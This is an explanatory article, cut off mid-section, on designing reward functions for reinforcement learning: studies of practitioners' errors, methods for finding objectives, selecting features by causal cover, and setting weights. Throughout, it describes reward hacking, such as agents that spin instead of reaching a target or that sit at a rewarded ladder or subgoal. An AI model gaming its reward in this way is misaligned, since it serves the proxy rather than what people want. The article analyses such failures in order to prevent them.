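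To see how much the setup matters, the researchers generated 5,196 reward functions for the game, leaving out those that obviously rewarded the wrong behaviour. They used each one to train ten agents for 2,000 games and ranked the functions by how often the agents ate during training. They then repeated this with a different discount factor or learning rate. The learning rate controls how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates. If some reward functions were better regardless of the setup, the rankings should have been similar. The researchers compared them using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

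| What changed | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 0.11 |

The researchers could therefore predict almost nothing about how well a reward function would work in one setup from how well it worked in another. This is partly to be expected when the discount factor changes, because a different discount can change which policy is best. But the rankings of reward functions were almost as unrelated when the learning rate changed, which affects only how the agent learns and not which policy is best.

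Some of the disagreement must be noise, since ten training runs give only a rough estimate of how good a reward function is. But the largest differences were real. Booth and colleagues retrained agents 1,000 times with the reward values [-1.0, -1.0, -1.0, 0.1]. During training, the agents averaged about 47 steps per game without hunger with a discount factor of 0.8, but about 6 with 0.99.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. The researchers trained agents with four common algorithms on 107 reward functions that participants had written during the study and that worked in the easier layouts. This gave six pairs of rankings. Five of the six values of τ lay between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth was 0.25. For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 functions was the plain [0, 0, 1, 1].

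The practitioners' own choices also showed signs of overfitting. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 people who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. They retrained agents on every reward function these people had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a rejected reward function did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. For example, participant P20 rejected [-0.1, 0.1, -0.1, 1] in favour of [-5, 15, 5, 100]. With one of the algorithms, agents trained on the rejected function ate about 28 times per game during training, while agents trained on the submitted one hardly ate at all.

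The 68% figure probably overstates the problem. A rejected function only had to win with one of three algorithms, and a lead of four meals per game was enough. When the researchers averaged results across all three algorithms, the share fell to 46%, or 11 of 24 people. Neither measure checks whether the submitted function was better in the participant's own setup, as the definition of overfitting requires, so some participants may simply have made a poor choice.

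People without training in reinforcement learning can find it hard to tell why an agent performs poorly. The reward function may be wrong, or it may be right but poorly suited to the algorithm. Booth and colleagues recommend writing one reward function to state the task and, if necessary, a second to help the agent learn. A domain expert could then check the first without knowing anything about learning rates. An engineer could change the second freely, as long as everyone judged the trained agent by the first.

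These results have limited scope. They come from a single game, Hungry Thirsty, whose designers knew exactly what counted as success. Sessions were also short, and a practitioner working on a real product would have more time to catch an agent that never leaves the water.

### Priorities in place of numbers

If practitioners find it hard to choose four numbers, it may be better not to ask novices for numbers at all. Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* with 409 people online, 34% of whom had some programming experience and 8% some reinforcement learning experience. Participants programmed a simulated household robot by dragging blocks around a screen. Typical tasks were delivering coffee to a person whose location varied and moving all the toys out of the kitchen.

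The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four interfaces and three of ten tasks. Two interfaces used ordinary programming, as a sequence of steps or as if-then rules. In the other two, which used reinforcement learning, participants stated goals and marked each one as high, medium or low priority, and the software turned these labels into rewards of 5, 3 and 1. The "goal-only" version required nothing else. In the "full" version, participants also had to choose which actions the robot could take and which facts it should track.

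| Interface | Correct programs | Average number of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of steps | 72% | 6.2 |
| If-then rules | 68% | 10.2 |
| Goals only | 60% | 2.8 |
| Goals, actions and facts | 51% | 8.7 |

The results partly support Ayalew and colleagues' description of the goal-only interface as a viable alternative to ordinary programming. Its programs were by far the shortest, and people did better with it than with if-then rules when the robot had to handle many possible situations, such as a toy that could be in any room. But people who wrote out the steps had a significantly higher success rate overall, and 40% of the goal-only programs were wrong.

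Many of the errors resemble those in the other two studies. Of the 50 people who submitted incorrect goal-only programs, 17 listed every stage of the job as a goal instead of only the final result, much as Rani's participants included "holding the suitcase". In this system, such a goal can cause the same problem as P25's 0.3 points for standing at the water, because the robot receives the reward in every state that meets the goal. If "I am holding the mail" and "the mail is in the kitchen" both have high priority, a robot that stands still holding the mail earns 5 points a step, the same as if it had delivered it.

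Each priority label stood for a numerical weight that participants couldn't see or change. The tutorial, in the study's *Supplementary Material* (2025), told them that a robot unable to keep its battery charged and clean the room at the same time would choose the battery if that had the higher priority. But the robot maximises a weighted sum, so it need not follow the strict order of importance that the labels suggest. One step of meeting a high-priority goal is worth 5 points, while two steps of meeting a medium-priority goal are worth 6, or 5.76 with the researchers' reported discount factor of 0.92.

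Another ten of the 50 misunderstood what the robot could sense. It could detect only what was in the same room and had no memory of what it had seen elsewhere. So to have the toys cleared out of the kitchen, a participant had to ask for a state in which the robot was in the kitchen and saw no toys there, even though its last delivery would have taken it to another room. People using the full interface also had to choose the relevant facts and actions themselves. Of the 53 who got a program wrong, 26 had left out something the robot needed.

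## How do people find the features that matter to them?

People can only give a weight to a feature that somebody has thought of. To help people think of the right features, Shi and Knox borrow a method from decision analysis, a field that helps people and organisations make hard choices.

### Asking why each objective matters

In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney argued that people usually make decisions backwards, looking at the available options before working out what they want. His example is John, a student who interviews with the firms that recruit on campus, asks around at home and picks one of the five jobs he finds. Keeney would have John first decide what he wants from the next few years, such as useful skills and life in a new region, and then look for jobs that offer it. Reward designers can make the same mistake by rewarding whatever their simulator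 happens to record.

In a later article with the same title, written for oil and gas engineers, Keeney describes the method in four steps:

1. Write a wish list of everything you hope to achieve.
2. Double the number of items on it.
3. Look for more by thinking about possible options, their consequences, your goals and constraints, and broad categories such as cost or health.
4. Ask of each item why you care about it, what you mean by it and whether it is part of something more general.

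The fourth step separates fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake, from means objectives, which matter only because they lead to something else. For an oil pipeline, following safety procedures is a means to sound construction, which is a means to fewer accidents. Fewer accidents matter because they save lives and protect the environment. Those two objectives are fundamental, so people can stop asking why each objective matters once they reach them.

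Keeney leaves means objectives out when he compares options, because including them would count the same benefit twice. Suppose a passenger dislikes traffic only because it makes trips longer. One route takes 28 minutes, six of them in traffic, and another takes 32 minutes with no traffic. The passenger would prefer the first, but a reward function that subtracts one point per minute and another point per minute in traffic gives returns of −34 and −32, so the car would take the slower route. If the passenger also dislikes traffic because constant stopping makes them feel sick, asking why they dislike it should reveal this, and comfort can be added as a separate objective.

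Whether an objective is fundamental depends on the person and the decision. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, note that some people study only to earn more, while others enjoy knowing things. In the case of a car, a short trip gets the passenger to work on time, which helps them keep their job, which pays the rent, and so on. According to a chapter-by-chapter summary of *Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney limits such chains by matching the objectives to the actions under consideration. A car's driving affects how long a trip takes but has very little effect on whether the passenger keeps their job, so it is sensible to treat a short trip as the fundamental objective.

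### From objectives to measurements

Shi and Knox use this method as the first step in designing a reward function. The person keeps asking why until the fundamental objectives cover everything on the original list, and then looks for at least one outcome variable, a measurable quantity, to stand in for each. The paper illustrates this with driving:

| First answers | Fundamental objective | Outcome variable |
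|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic, avoid construction | Less time | Trip duration in seconds |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Lower cost | Trip cost in dollars |
| Drive safely, drive smoothly | Fewer collisions | Peak acceleration, or jerk (how fast acceleration changes) |
| Drive safely, drive smoothly | Less passenger discomfort | Passenger satisfaction as a single number |

Working back to fundamental objectives is useful because they cover cases nobody listed. For example, trip duration includes the delay behind a slow tractor, which "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" might miss.

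Choosing the measurement deserves as much care as choosing the objective, but Keeney and Gregory (2005) write in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* that people typically give it too little thought. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Keeney describes how people who drew up alternative air pollution standards usually judged them by pollutant concentrations, although the public also cared about health, visibility and jobs.

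Shi and Knox suggest remedies for three problems with outcome variables:

- If nothing measurable stands in for an objective, split it into more concrete parts. Discomfort might become noise, nausea and sudden stops.
- If the agent's training can't include the measurement, use something that causes the outcome and is observable. A simulated car has no passenger to ask about satisfaction, but the simulator can count hard brakes.
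- If the agent can game the measurement, use several, chosen so that doing well on all of them requires roughly the behaviour the person wants. A car penalised only for hard braking might swerve around obstacles instead, so the designer could also penalise sideways acceleration.

The second remedy sits awkwardly with Keeney's method, because the causes of an outcome are often means objectives. Suppose a designer replaces collisions with the distance to the car in front. That avoids double counting, since only one of the two is in the reward function, but it also tells the car how to be safe, and a car can keep a very large distance by crawling along. Shi and Knox criticise shaping for the same fault, that it builds in people's ideas about how to do the task. The third remedy requires the designer to foresee how an agent might game each measurement, which is hard even for practitioners. It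 also adds features, and each one needs a weight. (Pruning the list is a separate step.)

### Peak acceleration as a measure of collisions

Shi and Knox chose peak acceleration as their measurement for collisions, which looks reasonable but can go wrong. It does identify violent crashes, because a car that hits a wall at 50 km/h and stops in a tenth of a second decelerates at about 140 m/s², while emergency braking reaches roughly 8 m/s².

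If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 36 km/h without braking, it loses only about 0.5 m/s of speed because it is so much heavier. If that takes a tenth of a second, its deceleration is about 5 m/s². A car that brakes as hard as it can and stops in time reaches 8 m/s². A reward function that penalises peak acceleration therefore ranks hitting the pedestrian above stopping for them.

Peak acceleration also misses crashes that the car causes but isn't part of, for instance by cutting in front of a lorry. Because it records only the highest value in a trip, a second hard impact adds no penalty unless it is harder than the first.

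Simulators can usually detect collisions directly, so a count of collisions, perhaps weighted by severity, would be better. Acceleration could then measure comfort, which it suits much better. On real roads, collisions are too rare and too harmful to learn from, so a designer would also need some measure of near misses. A traffic planner might well spot the problem with the pedestrian, but Shi and Knox's paper reports no trial with people, so there is no evidence either way.

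### How many objectives people leave out

Asking why can only improve a list that already has something on it. Bond and colleagues ran three studies of how complete people's own lists are. Business students first wrote down every objective that mattered to them in a decision they had recently made or were about to make. Then they saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the relevant ones and marked which of these matched something they had already written.

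| Decision | Participants | Relevant objectives | Already on their own list | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an MBA course | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing an MBA course (executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

On average, people missed slightly more than half. The internship students had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and permission to consult others, but they did no better.

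The objectives that participants missed mattered to them. In the second study, participants ranked their ten most important objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Of these participants, 79% had missed at least one of their top five, and 35% had missed the most important one. The internship students rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed. They gave only 2.9 to an invented objective the researchers had added, so they weren't simply approving everything they saw.

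"Half" may be too pessimistic for reward design. The researchers didn't separate means objectives from fundamental ones, and the internship list included items such as "Enhances my resume", which most people probably want as a means to something else. A passenger who lists "avoid traffic" but forgets "avoid construction" will still identify trip duration by asking why avoiding traffic matters. However, the matching was generous. One student counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as a match for "helps me make good networking contacts", which made that student's list look more complete than it was.

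Experienced people left out objectives too. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each on the objectives of Seagate Software, a new company formed from about a dozen others. He prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and society, and later sent them their lists to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, of which the average executive had named 14, or 36%.

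These results seem to conflict with those of Rani and colleagues, whose participants more often put too much into their reward tables than too little. But those tables already named every relevant fact, so participants only had to recognise what mattered, as with a master list. Non-experts who start without a list have to recall what matters, which is harder.

Bond and colleagues had no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions. A student who forgets to write down "location" may still notice on a visit that the town is dreary, but a learning agent can't make up for a feature missing from its reward function.

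### Prompts that help

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) studied why people overlook so many of their own objectives. They asked students to list their objectives for buying a poster, then showed them a master list and asked why they had missed some. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49% said they had thought too narrowly and 36% said they hadn't thought hard enough. The earlier data fitted both explanations, as people had listed several objectives of one kind, such as career benefits, and hardly any of another.

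In the largest experiment, 295 MBA students first listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship. The researchers then randomly assigned each student to one of six prompts asking for more objectives. In all but the first prompt, students were initially told that people typically list fewer than half of their important objectives at the first attempt.

| Prompt | Objectives added on average | People who added any |
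|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add anything missing | 0.55 | 20% |
| Explanation, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Explanation, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Explanation, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Explanation, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Explanation, then add any more under four category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Asking people to check their list barely helped, apparently because most of them thought it was complete. Telling them it was probably incomplete produced most of the improvement, and an ambitious target helped further. People rated the additions about as highly as their original objectives (7.2 and 7.3 out of 9), so the additions don't seem to have been padding. They still recognised many more objectives when they saw the master list.

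Examples were less useful. In another experiment, with 158 MBA students, some first saw four sample objectives, all about a school's reputation or quality. They later recognised, on average, 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who had no help. The researchers suspect the samples kept students thinking about the same kind of objective. Students who saw category headings at the start wrote longer lists (12.7 objectives instead of 9.2) but still missed 7.9, so the extra items mostly added detail.

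Haag, Zürcher and Lienert (2019), in *Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning*, tested prompts outside business schools, on 71 stakeholders in five real decisions about wastewater systems in Switzerland. These participants are closer to the domain experts who would design rewards. Unaided, they named an average of 3.3 objectives. Category headings and an exercise in taking other people's perspectives didn't help much, but a master list raised the average to 12. Ticking a box takes less thought than writing a line, so some of that increase may come from objectives they cared little about. Five to nine people were enough to produce all the distinct objectives for a decision, which numbered 30 to 38.

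Together, these studies suggest that each person should first write a list alone, since people in a group tend to follow one another's ideas. They should then be told that about half of the features are probably missing, and try to double the list. They should see a master list only after that. For driving, the attributes that Knox and colleagues collected would be a good start for the master list. A language model could draft one for other tasks, though Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, found that GPT-4o Mini, a model that is now old, left both speed and comfort off its lists for automated driving.

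Nobody in these experiments was designing a reward function. The prompts would probably work for that too, because it also requires people to remember what they want, but a passenger's car trip may involve fewer objectives than a choice of career.

### Learning features from comparisons

People can also discover what matters to them by comparing examples and explaining their choices. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, tested this using imaginary mushrooms with six features: texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. An ordinary preference query asks which of two mushrooms is better. The researchers also asked which was better on each feature, such as colour, and had people describe in words which features had mattered.

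Their method treats any feature that a person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. If someone prefers mushroom A to mushroom B because of its colour, they should still prefer A if the two swapped weights. The software can therefore create new comparisons by swapping the unmentioned features. If the mushrooms differ in all six features and the person mentions only one, there are 2⁵ ways to swap or keep the other five, so one answer provides 32 comparisons.

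In simulations with perfectly accurate answers, this method learned the correct reward function from fewer examples than ordinary comparisons did. The advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered. Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people online and assigned 12 to each of three types of query: mushrooms only, mushrooms and features, or mushrooms and features with a description. Each person answered 30 queries. The full method again learned more accurately, especially when few features mattered.

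People who compared features without describing them found the task harder than those who compared only mushrooms, and took longer. Those who also wrote descriptions did not report significantly more difficulty or take significantly longer. This is odd because, according to the paper, they answered all the same questions and also wrote the descriptions. With 12 people in each group, the result may be due to chance, so the study is weak evidence that writing descriptions takes no extra effort.

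The researchers also gave participants reward functions to follow instead of their own tastes, and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score. Someone who has just worked out a score from colour and smell can easily name those features as the reasons, but a passenger may not know exactly why one trip seemed better, or may mention only the most obvious reason.

If a person gives an incomplete reason for a preference, the software can learn from a comparison that the person disagrees with. Take the passenger whose weights are 1 for a minute, 2 for a dollar and 3 for a hard brake. They prefer a trip of 30 minutes, 10 dollars and one hard brake (a total of 53) to one of 24 minutes, 12 dollars and three hard brakes (57), and explain that it's cheaper. The software would treat hard braking as irrelevant, swap the number of hard brakes between the trips, and assume that the passenger still prefers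 the first. But the first trip would then total 59 and the second 51, so the passenger would prefer the second.

The mushroom study also could not show whether people can reveal a feature that the designer has missed, because the six features were fixed from the start. To reveal one, people need to see more than the features the designer chose. If each route were shown only as a row of numbers, the passenger could not tell which one passes the school. On a map or in a video, the passenger could spot the school and object, and the designer could then ask why.

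## Which candidate features should go into the reward?

Prompts and master lists can easily leave a person with thirty outcome variables, and few reward functions should use them all. Some will overlap, so including them all would count the same harm twice. The designer also has to measure every feature throughout training, and each extra weight means more questions for the person to answer.

### What goes wrong with a long list

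Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Suppose a scrape does 500 dollars of damage to the car and 300 to somebody's fence. A designer who sets the collision penalty at 800 and also charges for repairs penalizes the scrape by 1,300, because the damage to the car is counted twice. Deleting the repair penalty would leave out ordinary wear, and deleting the collision penalty would leave out harm to people. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and damage to the car. The designer can then drop the last part, because the repair penalty already includes it.

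ACT Treasury, the finance department of the Australian Capital Territory, warns public project planners that judging one characteristic under two criteria can push an option up or down the ranking. In its *Multi-Criteria Analysis approach*, it tells project teams to use five to ten criteria. People also tend to give an objective more total weight when it has more parts, so a list with four features for comfort and one for cost may tilt the weights towards comfort before anyone compares two trips.

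If two features always vary together, a person's choices can't show which one matters to them. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that should pick up a box big enough for toys. In every preference query, the large box is red and the small one is blue. The person always picks the large box, which fits a preference for size and a preference for red equally well, and more queries of the same kind won't help. If the robot later meets a large blue box and a small red one, it may choose the small one. The designer can drop colour from the list of features, ask for the person's reason, or include a large blue box in a query.

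Irrelevant features can do harm even when the learned reward agrees with nearly every comparison. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward functions on about 52,000 simulated preferences. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target. The learned reward ranked 96.6% of new pairs correctly, but the agent trained on it learned to fold its arm and spin, and reached the target only 10% of the time. An agent trained on the true reward reached it 83% of the time. Performance fell almost linearly as the researchers left in more irrelevant features, such as joint angles. These rewards were neural networks that could combine features in complex ways, so a weighted sum of a few features should be less vulnerable.

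A language model may be able to filter out some irrelevant features. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a language model estimate how likely each feature was to be irrelevant to a robot's task, then pulled the weights of the probably irrelevant features towards zero. This improved on the standard method in two simulated tasks, each with four relevant features and four distractors, such as a banana on the worktop. In a separate study with 12 people, the researchers themselves specified which features were relevant, so it didn't test the language model's filter.

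Some practitioners keep the list of features short to make the reward easier to tune. Rewards for humanoid robots often have more than 20 terms, according to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025). The team trained robots to walk over rough ground with fewer than ten. They also changed the learning algorithm, so it isn't clear how much the shorter list contributed.

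### Covering the list at the lowest cost

Shi and Knox turn the choice of features into a problem that a computer can solve exactly. Someone first draws a causal graph, with a dot for each outcome variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Each variable gets a score for how unattractive it is as a reward feature, which can reflect how hard it is to measure, how good the measurement is, or any other drawback. The designer then marks the variables that the reward must account for, which Shi and Knox call demand nodes.

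The reward doesn't have to include a demanded variable if it includes that variable's causes. The exact rule is recursive. A selection of features covers a variable if

- the variable is in the selection, or
- the variable has at least one direct cause in the graph, and the selection covers all of its direct causes.

Suppose the graph for a car has five variables. Speeding (cost 3) and following distance (cost 4) both affect hard braking (cost 5), which affects passenger discomfort (cost 9) and collisions (cost 20). The designer demands discomfort and collisions, the two outcomes people care about.

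| Features selected | Covers both demands? | Total cost | Total cost if hard braking costs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort and collisions | Yes | 29 | 29 |
| Hard braking | Yes | 5 | 8 |
| Speeding and following distance | Yes | 7 | 7 |
| Speeding | No | 3 | 3 |

Hard braking is the cover with the lowest measurement burden, at 5. If its burden were 8, speeding and following distance together would have the lowest, at 7. Speeding alone isn't enough, because it leaves a second cause of hard braking uncovered.

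Five variables have few enough selections to check by hand, but thirty have more than a billion. Shi and Knox avoid checking each one by proving that a selection is a valid cover exactly when it blocks every path from a source (a variable with no causes in the graph) to a demanded variable. The example has four such paths, two from speeding and two from following distance, and all pass through hard braking.

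A demanded variable is uncovered if any path to it contains no selected variable. The source of that path is uncovered because it isn't selected and has no causes. Each later variable on the path is also unselected and has an uncovered cause, so it is uncovered too. If every path contains a selected variable, every demanded variable is covered. When a demanded variable isn't selected itself, each path to it must be blocked at one of its direct causes or earlier. The same argument applies to each of those causes and continues back to the sources, which must be selected if nothing after them blocks the path.

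Finding the set of blocks with the lowest total cost is a standard problem called minimum cut. Each variable is like a pipe whose capacity is its cost, joined to the others by connectors of unlimited capacity. Water enters at the sources and leaves at the demanded variables. The largest possible flow equals the smallest total capacity of any set of pipes that would stop the flow if closed, a result known as the max-flow min-cut theorem. In the example, speeding and following distance can carry 3 + 4 = 7 units, but hard braking lets only 5 through, so it is the bottleneck. If its capacity rises to 8, all 7 units get through and the two sources become the bottleneck. Well-known algorithms find the maximum flow in polynomial time.

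The method finds the list with the lowest point total, which isn't always the shortest list. The result therefore depends on what the points cover. Suppose each weight adds 2 points for the person's effort. If measuring hard braking adds 8 points, its total is 10, while speeding and following distance together total 11, so hard braking is again the better choice.

### Rewarding the causes instead of the outcomes

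Both minimum covers leave out discomfort and collisions, the only two variables the designer required. A reward that penalizes only hard braking, like one that penalizes only peak acceleration, ranks hitting a cyclist without braking above braking hard to stop in time. The arrow from hard braking to collisions is correct, because a sudden stop can cause a rear-end crash, but braking also prevents crashes. The graph shows that one variable affects another, but not whether it makes the other more or less likely.

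A reward based only on speed and following distance would not penalise every crash. A car can stay under the speed limit, keep a long way back from the car in front, and still crash by driving through a red light.

Knox, who co-wrote the causal cover method, had documented this kind of mistake in an earlier survey with colleagues. Of the 19 papers on autonomous driving they surveyed, 13 clearly rewarded or penalised means to an end, for example by rewarding the car for keeping its distance, staying in the centre of its lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

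A penalty for fuel use could also discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, but Knox and colleagues argue that trading fuel against collisions can be worthwhile because people care about both. If the weights are right, the car will burn the extra fuel whenever that prevents a serious enough crash. Lane changes have no correct weight in this sense, because a car that avoids more of them may be giving up something people want for no benefit.

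Shi and Knox say their framework reduces reward hacking (high reward for behaviour nobody wanted) because it bases rewards on people's objectives rather than on intermediate behaviour. Asking why each objective matters helps keep the reward on those objectives, but the causal cover can then replace them with intermediate behaviour because it is easier to measure.

### How a small reward for a means can ruin the result

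Rewarding a means might seem a minor fault, since a means usually does lead to the end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a small reward for a means can produce the worst possible behaviour. Their example has three states:

- a common state, with a reward of 0
- an instrumental goal, with a reward of −1, which the agent must pass through
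- a terminal goal, with a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

At each step the agent can try to move on, or it can stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε. The human wants to maximize the long-run average reward per step.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always tries to move spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible. The worst possible policy is to reach the instrumental goal and stay there, losing a point on every step.

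Suppose the designer gives the agent 1 point at the instrumental goal, where the true reward is −1. An agent that stays there collects 1 point a step, while one that keeps moving collects 101 points every 102 steps, or 0.99 a step. Training would favour staying, even though the bonus is only a hundredth of the reward for reaching the terminal goal.

The general result covers mistakes of any size. Let r be the true reward and V the value of a state, which measures how much reward an agent can expect from there onwards under the best policy. A faulty reward r̂ conflates the two if it ranks policies as this mixture does:

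(1 − β)r + βV

The number β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. In the example, the instrumental goal's value is about 97 points higher than the common state's, because an agent at the instrumental goal is one step from the large reward. A β of 3% therefore raises the instrumental goal's reward from −1 to about 1.9, which is enough to make the agent stay there. The threshold for staying is just over 2%.

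Marklund and colleagues prove that for any degree of conflation above zero, the best policy under the faulty reward is the worst under the true one if M is large enough and ε is small enough. For 3% conflation, their proof assumes an M above 10,000 and an ε below 0.01, but less extreme values can suffice, as the numbers above show.

Learning the reward from people's comparisons can cause the same mistake. Suppose a person compares two moves from the same state and favours the one that leads somewhere more promising, but the software models the choice as if only immediate rewards counted. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the software then learns the value function, up to a constant, which is complete conflation. With ε = 0.01, this produces the worst policy for any M above about 1.01. Including means as well as ends in the list makes this mistake more likely, because people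 can easily give a means credit for what it leads to.

The theorem applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. They expect problems when the agent can't reach the most rewarding states often and can easily return to states that are unrewarding in themselves but lead to good ones. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level. One agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. It could finish the level only once, but it could keep collecting the reward for being at the top of the ladder.

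These conditions help explain why some rewards for means do little damage. Seo and colleagues' short list for walking robots includes terms for foot height, posture and an upright torso, which are mostly means, and the robots still learned to walk. The first condition doesn't hold there because the main reward, for moving at the commanded speed, is available on every step.

A car trip is closer to the three-state example, because the car can arrive only once. Suppose the car loses 1 point for each minute on the road and gains 2 for each minute at a safe following distance. Each extra minute at a safe distance then adds a net point, so the best policy is never to arrive. Replacing the 2-point reward with a 2-point penalty for each minute spent too close removes that incentive, because driving longer no longer adds points. When a means has to go into the reward, it is safer to penalize neglecting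 it than to reward pursuing it.

### What the method assumes

The causal cover depends on the graph being right. Shi and Knox assume that the causal relationships can be worked out, perhaps by a domain expert or software. A traffic planner may well draw a better graph than a reinforcement learning engineer, but a single missing arrow can change the answer. Suppose running red lights, which costs 2 to measure, also causes collisions. Hard braking alone no longer covers collisions, and the lowest-cost cover becomes hard braking plus red lights, at 7. If nobody draws that arrow, the algorithm still returns hard braking at 5 and doesn't flag the error.

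The method also doesn't allow loops, which is a difficulty when two features affect each other. Shi and Knox give the example of trip time and collisions. They keep the arrow from trip time to collisions and delete the reverse one, because trip time can be measured first. But if the graph shows no other cause of collisions, trip time now covers them, so the method leaves collisions out of the reward however easy they are to detect. A car trained to minimise trip time alone would drive faster.

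The rule for coverage also assumes that a variable's known causes fully determine it, which is rarely true. Suppose two trips each have two hard brakes, and on one trip the car is hit from behind. A reward based only on hard braking gives both trips the same return, so it can't match a preference for the trip without the collision. It could still rank policies correctly on average if every hard brake carried the same risk of collision, but training changes how the car drives, and therefore the risk. Tien and colleagues saw a similar relationship fail to hold for a simulated feeding robot. In the examples used to learn the reward, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face, so a lower signed distance to the mouth went with better feeding. The learned reward then favoured moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

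Even if the causes did determine the outcome, a weighted sum of them might not. Drivers often judge a safe gap in seconds, by dividing the distance to the car in front by their own speed. A gap of 20 metres at 10 metres per second and a gap of 60 metres at 30 metres per second are both two seconds. For a linear reward to treat them as equally safe, one extra metre per second of speed must cancel out two extra metres of gap. That reward ranks a gap of 1 metre at 10 metres per second (a tenth of a second) above a gap of 40 metres at 30 metres per second (1.3 seconds). The designer can fix this by using the gap in seconds as the feature, but only if they already know how speed and distance combine.

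Replacing outcomes with causes also makes the weights harder for a non-expert to judge. A passenger can say how bad a collision would be, but the right weight for a hard brake depends on how often hard braking leads to one. Suppose a collision is as bad as 100,000 extra minutes, and the discomfort of a hard brake is as bad as 3. If one hard brake in 10,000 leads to a collision, the penalty for each should be 10 + 3 = 13 minutes. If one in 100,000 does, the penalty should be only 1 + 3 = 4 minutes. Two passengers with identical preferences could therefore give different weights because they disagree about how often hard braking leads to a collision.

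### Keeping the outcomes in the reward

Shi and Knox let a variable's cost reflect its quality, so a designer could give hard braking a higher cost because it is a poor proxy for collisions. But someone then has to say how much worse it is, in the same units as the cost of a sensor, which is no easier than choosing a weight by hand.

Their simpler, greedy variant is safer in one respect, because it starts from the outcomes. The designer sets a budget and first checks whether the demanded variables fit within it. Discomfort and collisions together use 29 of a budget of 30, for example, so both stay in. If the demanded variables don't fit, the designer moves up the graph and replaces those that use the most budget with causes that use less.

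With a budget of 25, the result depends on which outcome the designer replaces first. Replacing discomfort with hard braking brings the total to exactly 25 and keeps collisions in the reward. Replacing collisions first lowers the total to 14 but removes collisions from the reward. Shi and Knox don't say which to replace first, so the designer should start with the outcomes whose causes are the best substitutes.

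In the greedy variant, the designer can also add means back in as shaping if the agent learns too slowly, preferably in the safe form that Ng, Harada and Russell proposed. Knox and colleagues also suggest temporary shaping, in which the designer starts training with a small collision penalty and raises it to its true value as the car improves.

The most direct remedy is to keep an outcome in the reward whenever the designer can measure it. Giving the outcome a low cost isn't enough. If a simulator could detect collisions at a cost of 1, the exact method would still choose hard braking alone, at a cost of 5, because hard braking covers both discomfort and collisions. The designer has to prevent other features from replacing the outcome, for instance by deleting every arrow that points to collisions, so that no other feature can cover it. At the original costs, the lowest-cost selection is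 then collisions and hard braking, at a total of 25.

Penalizing hard braking is much less dangerous in that reward, because the penalty now stands in only for discomfort, which a simulator can't measure. The passenger can set its weight without knowing about accident rates. The car still loses 3 points for an emergency stop, but it would lose 100,000 for hitting the cyclist, so it brakes.

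## How do comparisons between outcomes set the weights?

After choosing the features, the designer still has to set their weights, and practitioners often make mistakes when they write reward numbers by hand. The designer can instead infer the weights from comparisons. When the passenger preferred trip A to trip B, that answer ruled out all weights that made a dollar worth less than 1.25 minutes. Each further answer rules out more weights, and software can choose the questions so that a few answers leave only a narrow range.

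### How an answer removes weights

Suppose a person compares two trips. Let Δx₁, Δx₂ and so on be the differences between the trips' feature totals, first trip minus second. If the person prefers the first trip, the weights must satisfy

w₁Δx₁ + w₂Δx₂ + … + wₙΔxₙ ≥ 0

where n is the number of features. Now picture each possible set of weights as a point in a space with one axis per feature. The weights that make the two trips tie form a flat boundary through the origin, which cuts the space in half. The answer shows which half to keep.

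The third step of Shi and Knox's method repeats this cut:

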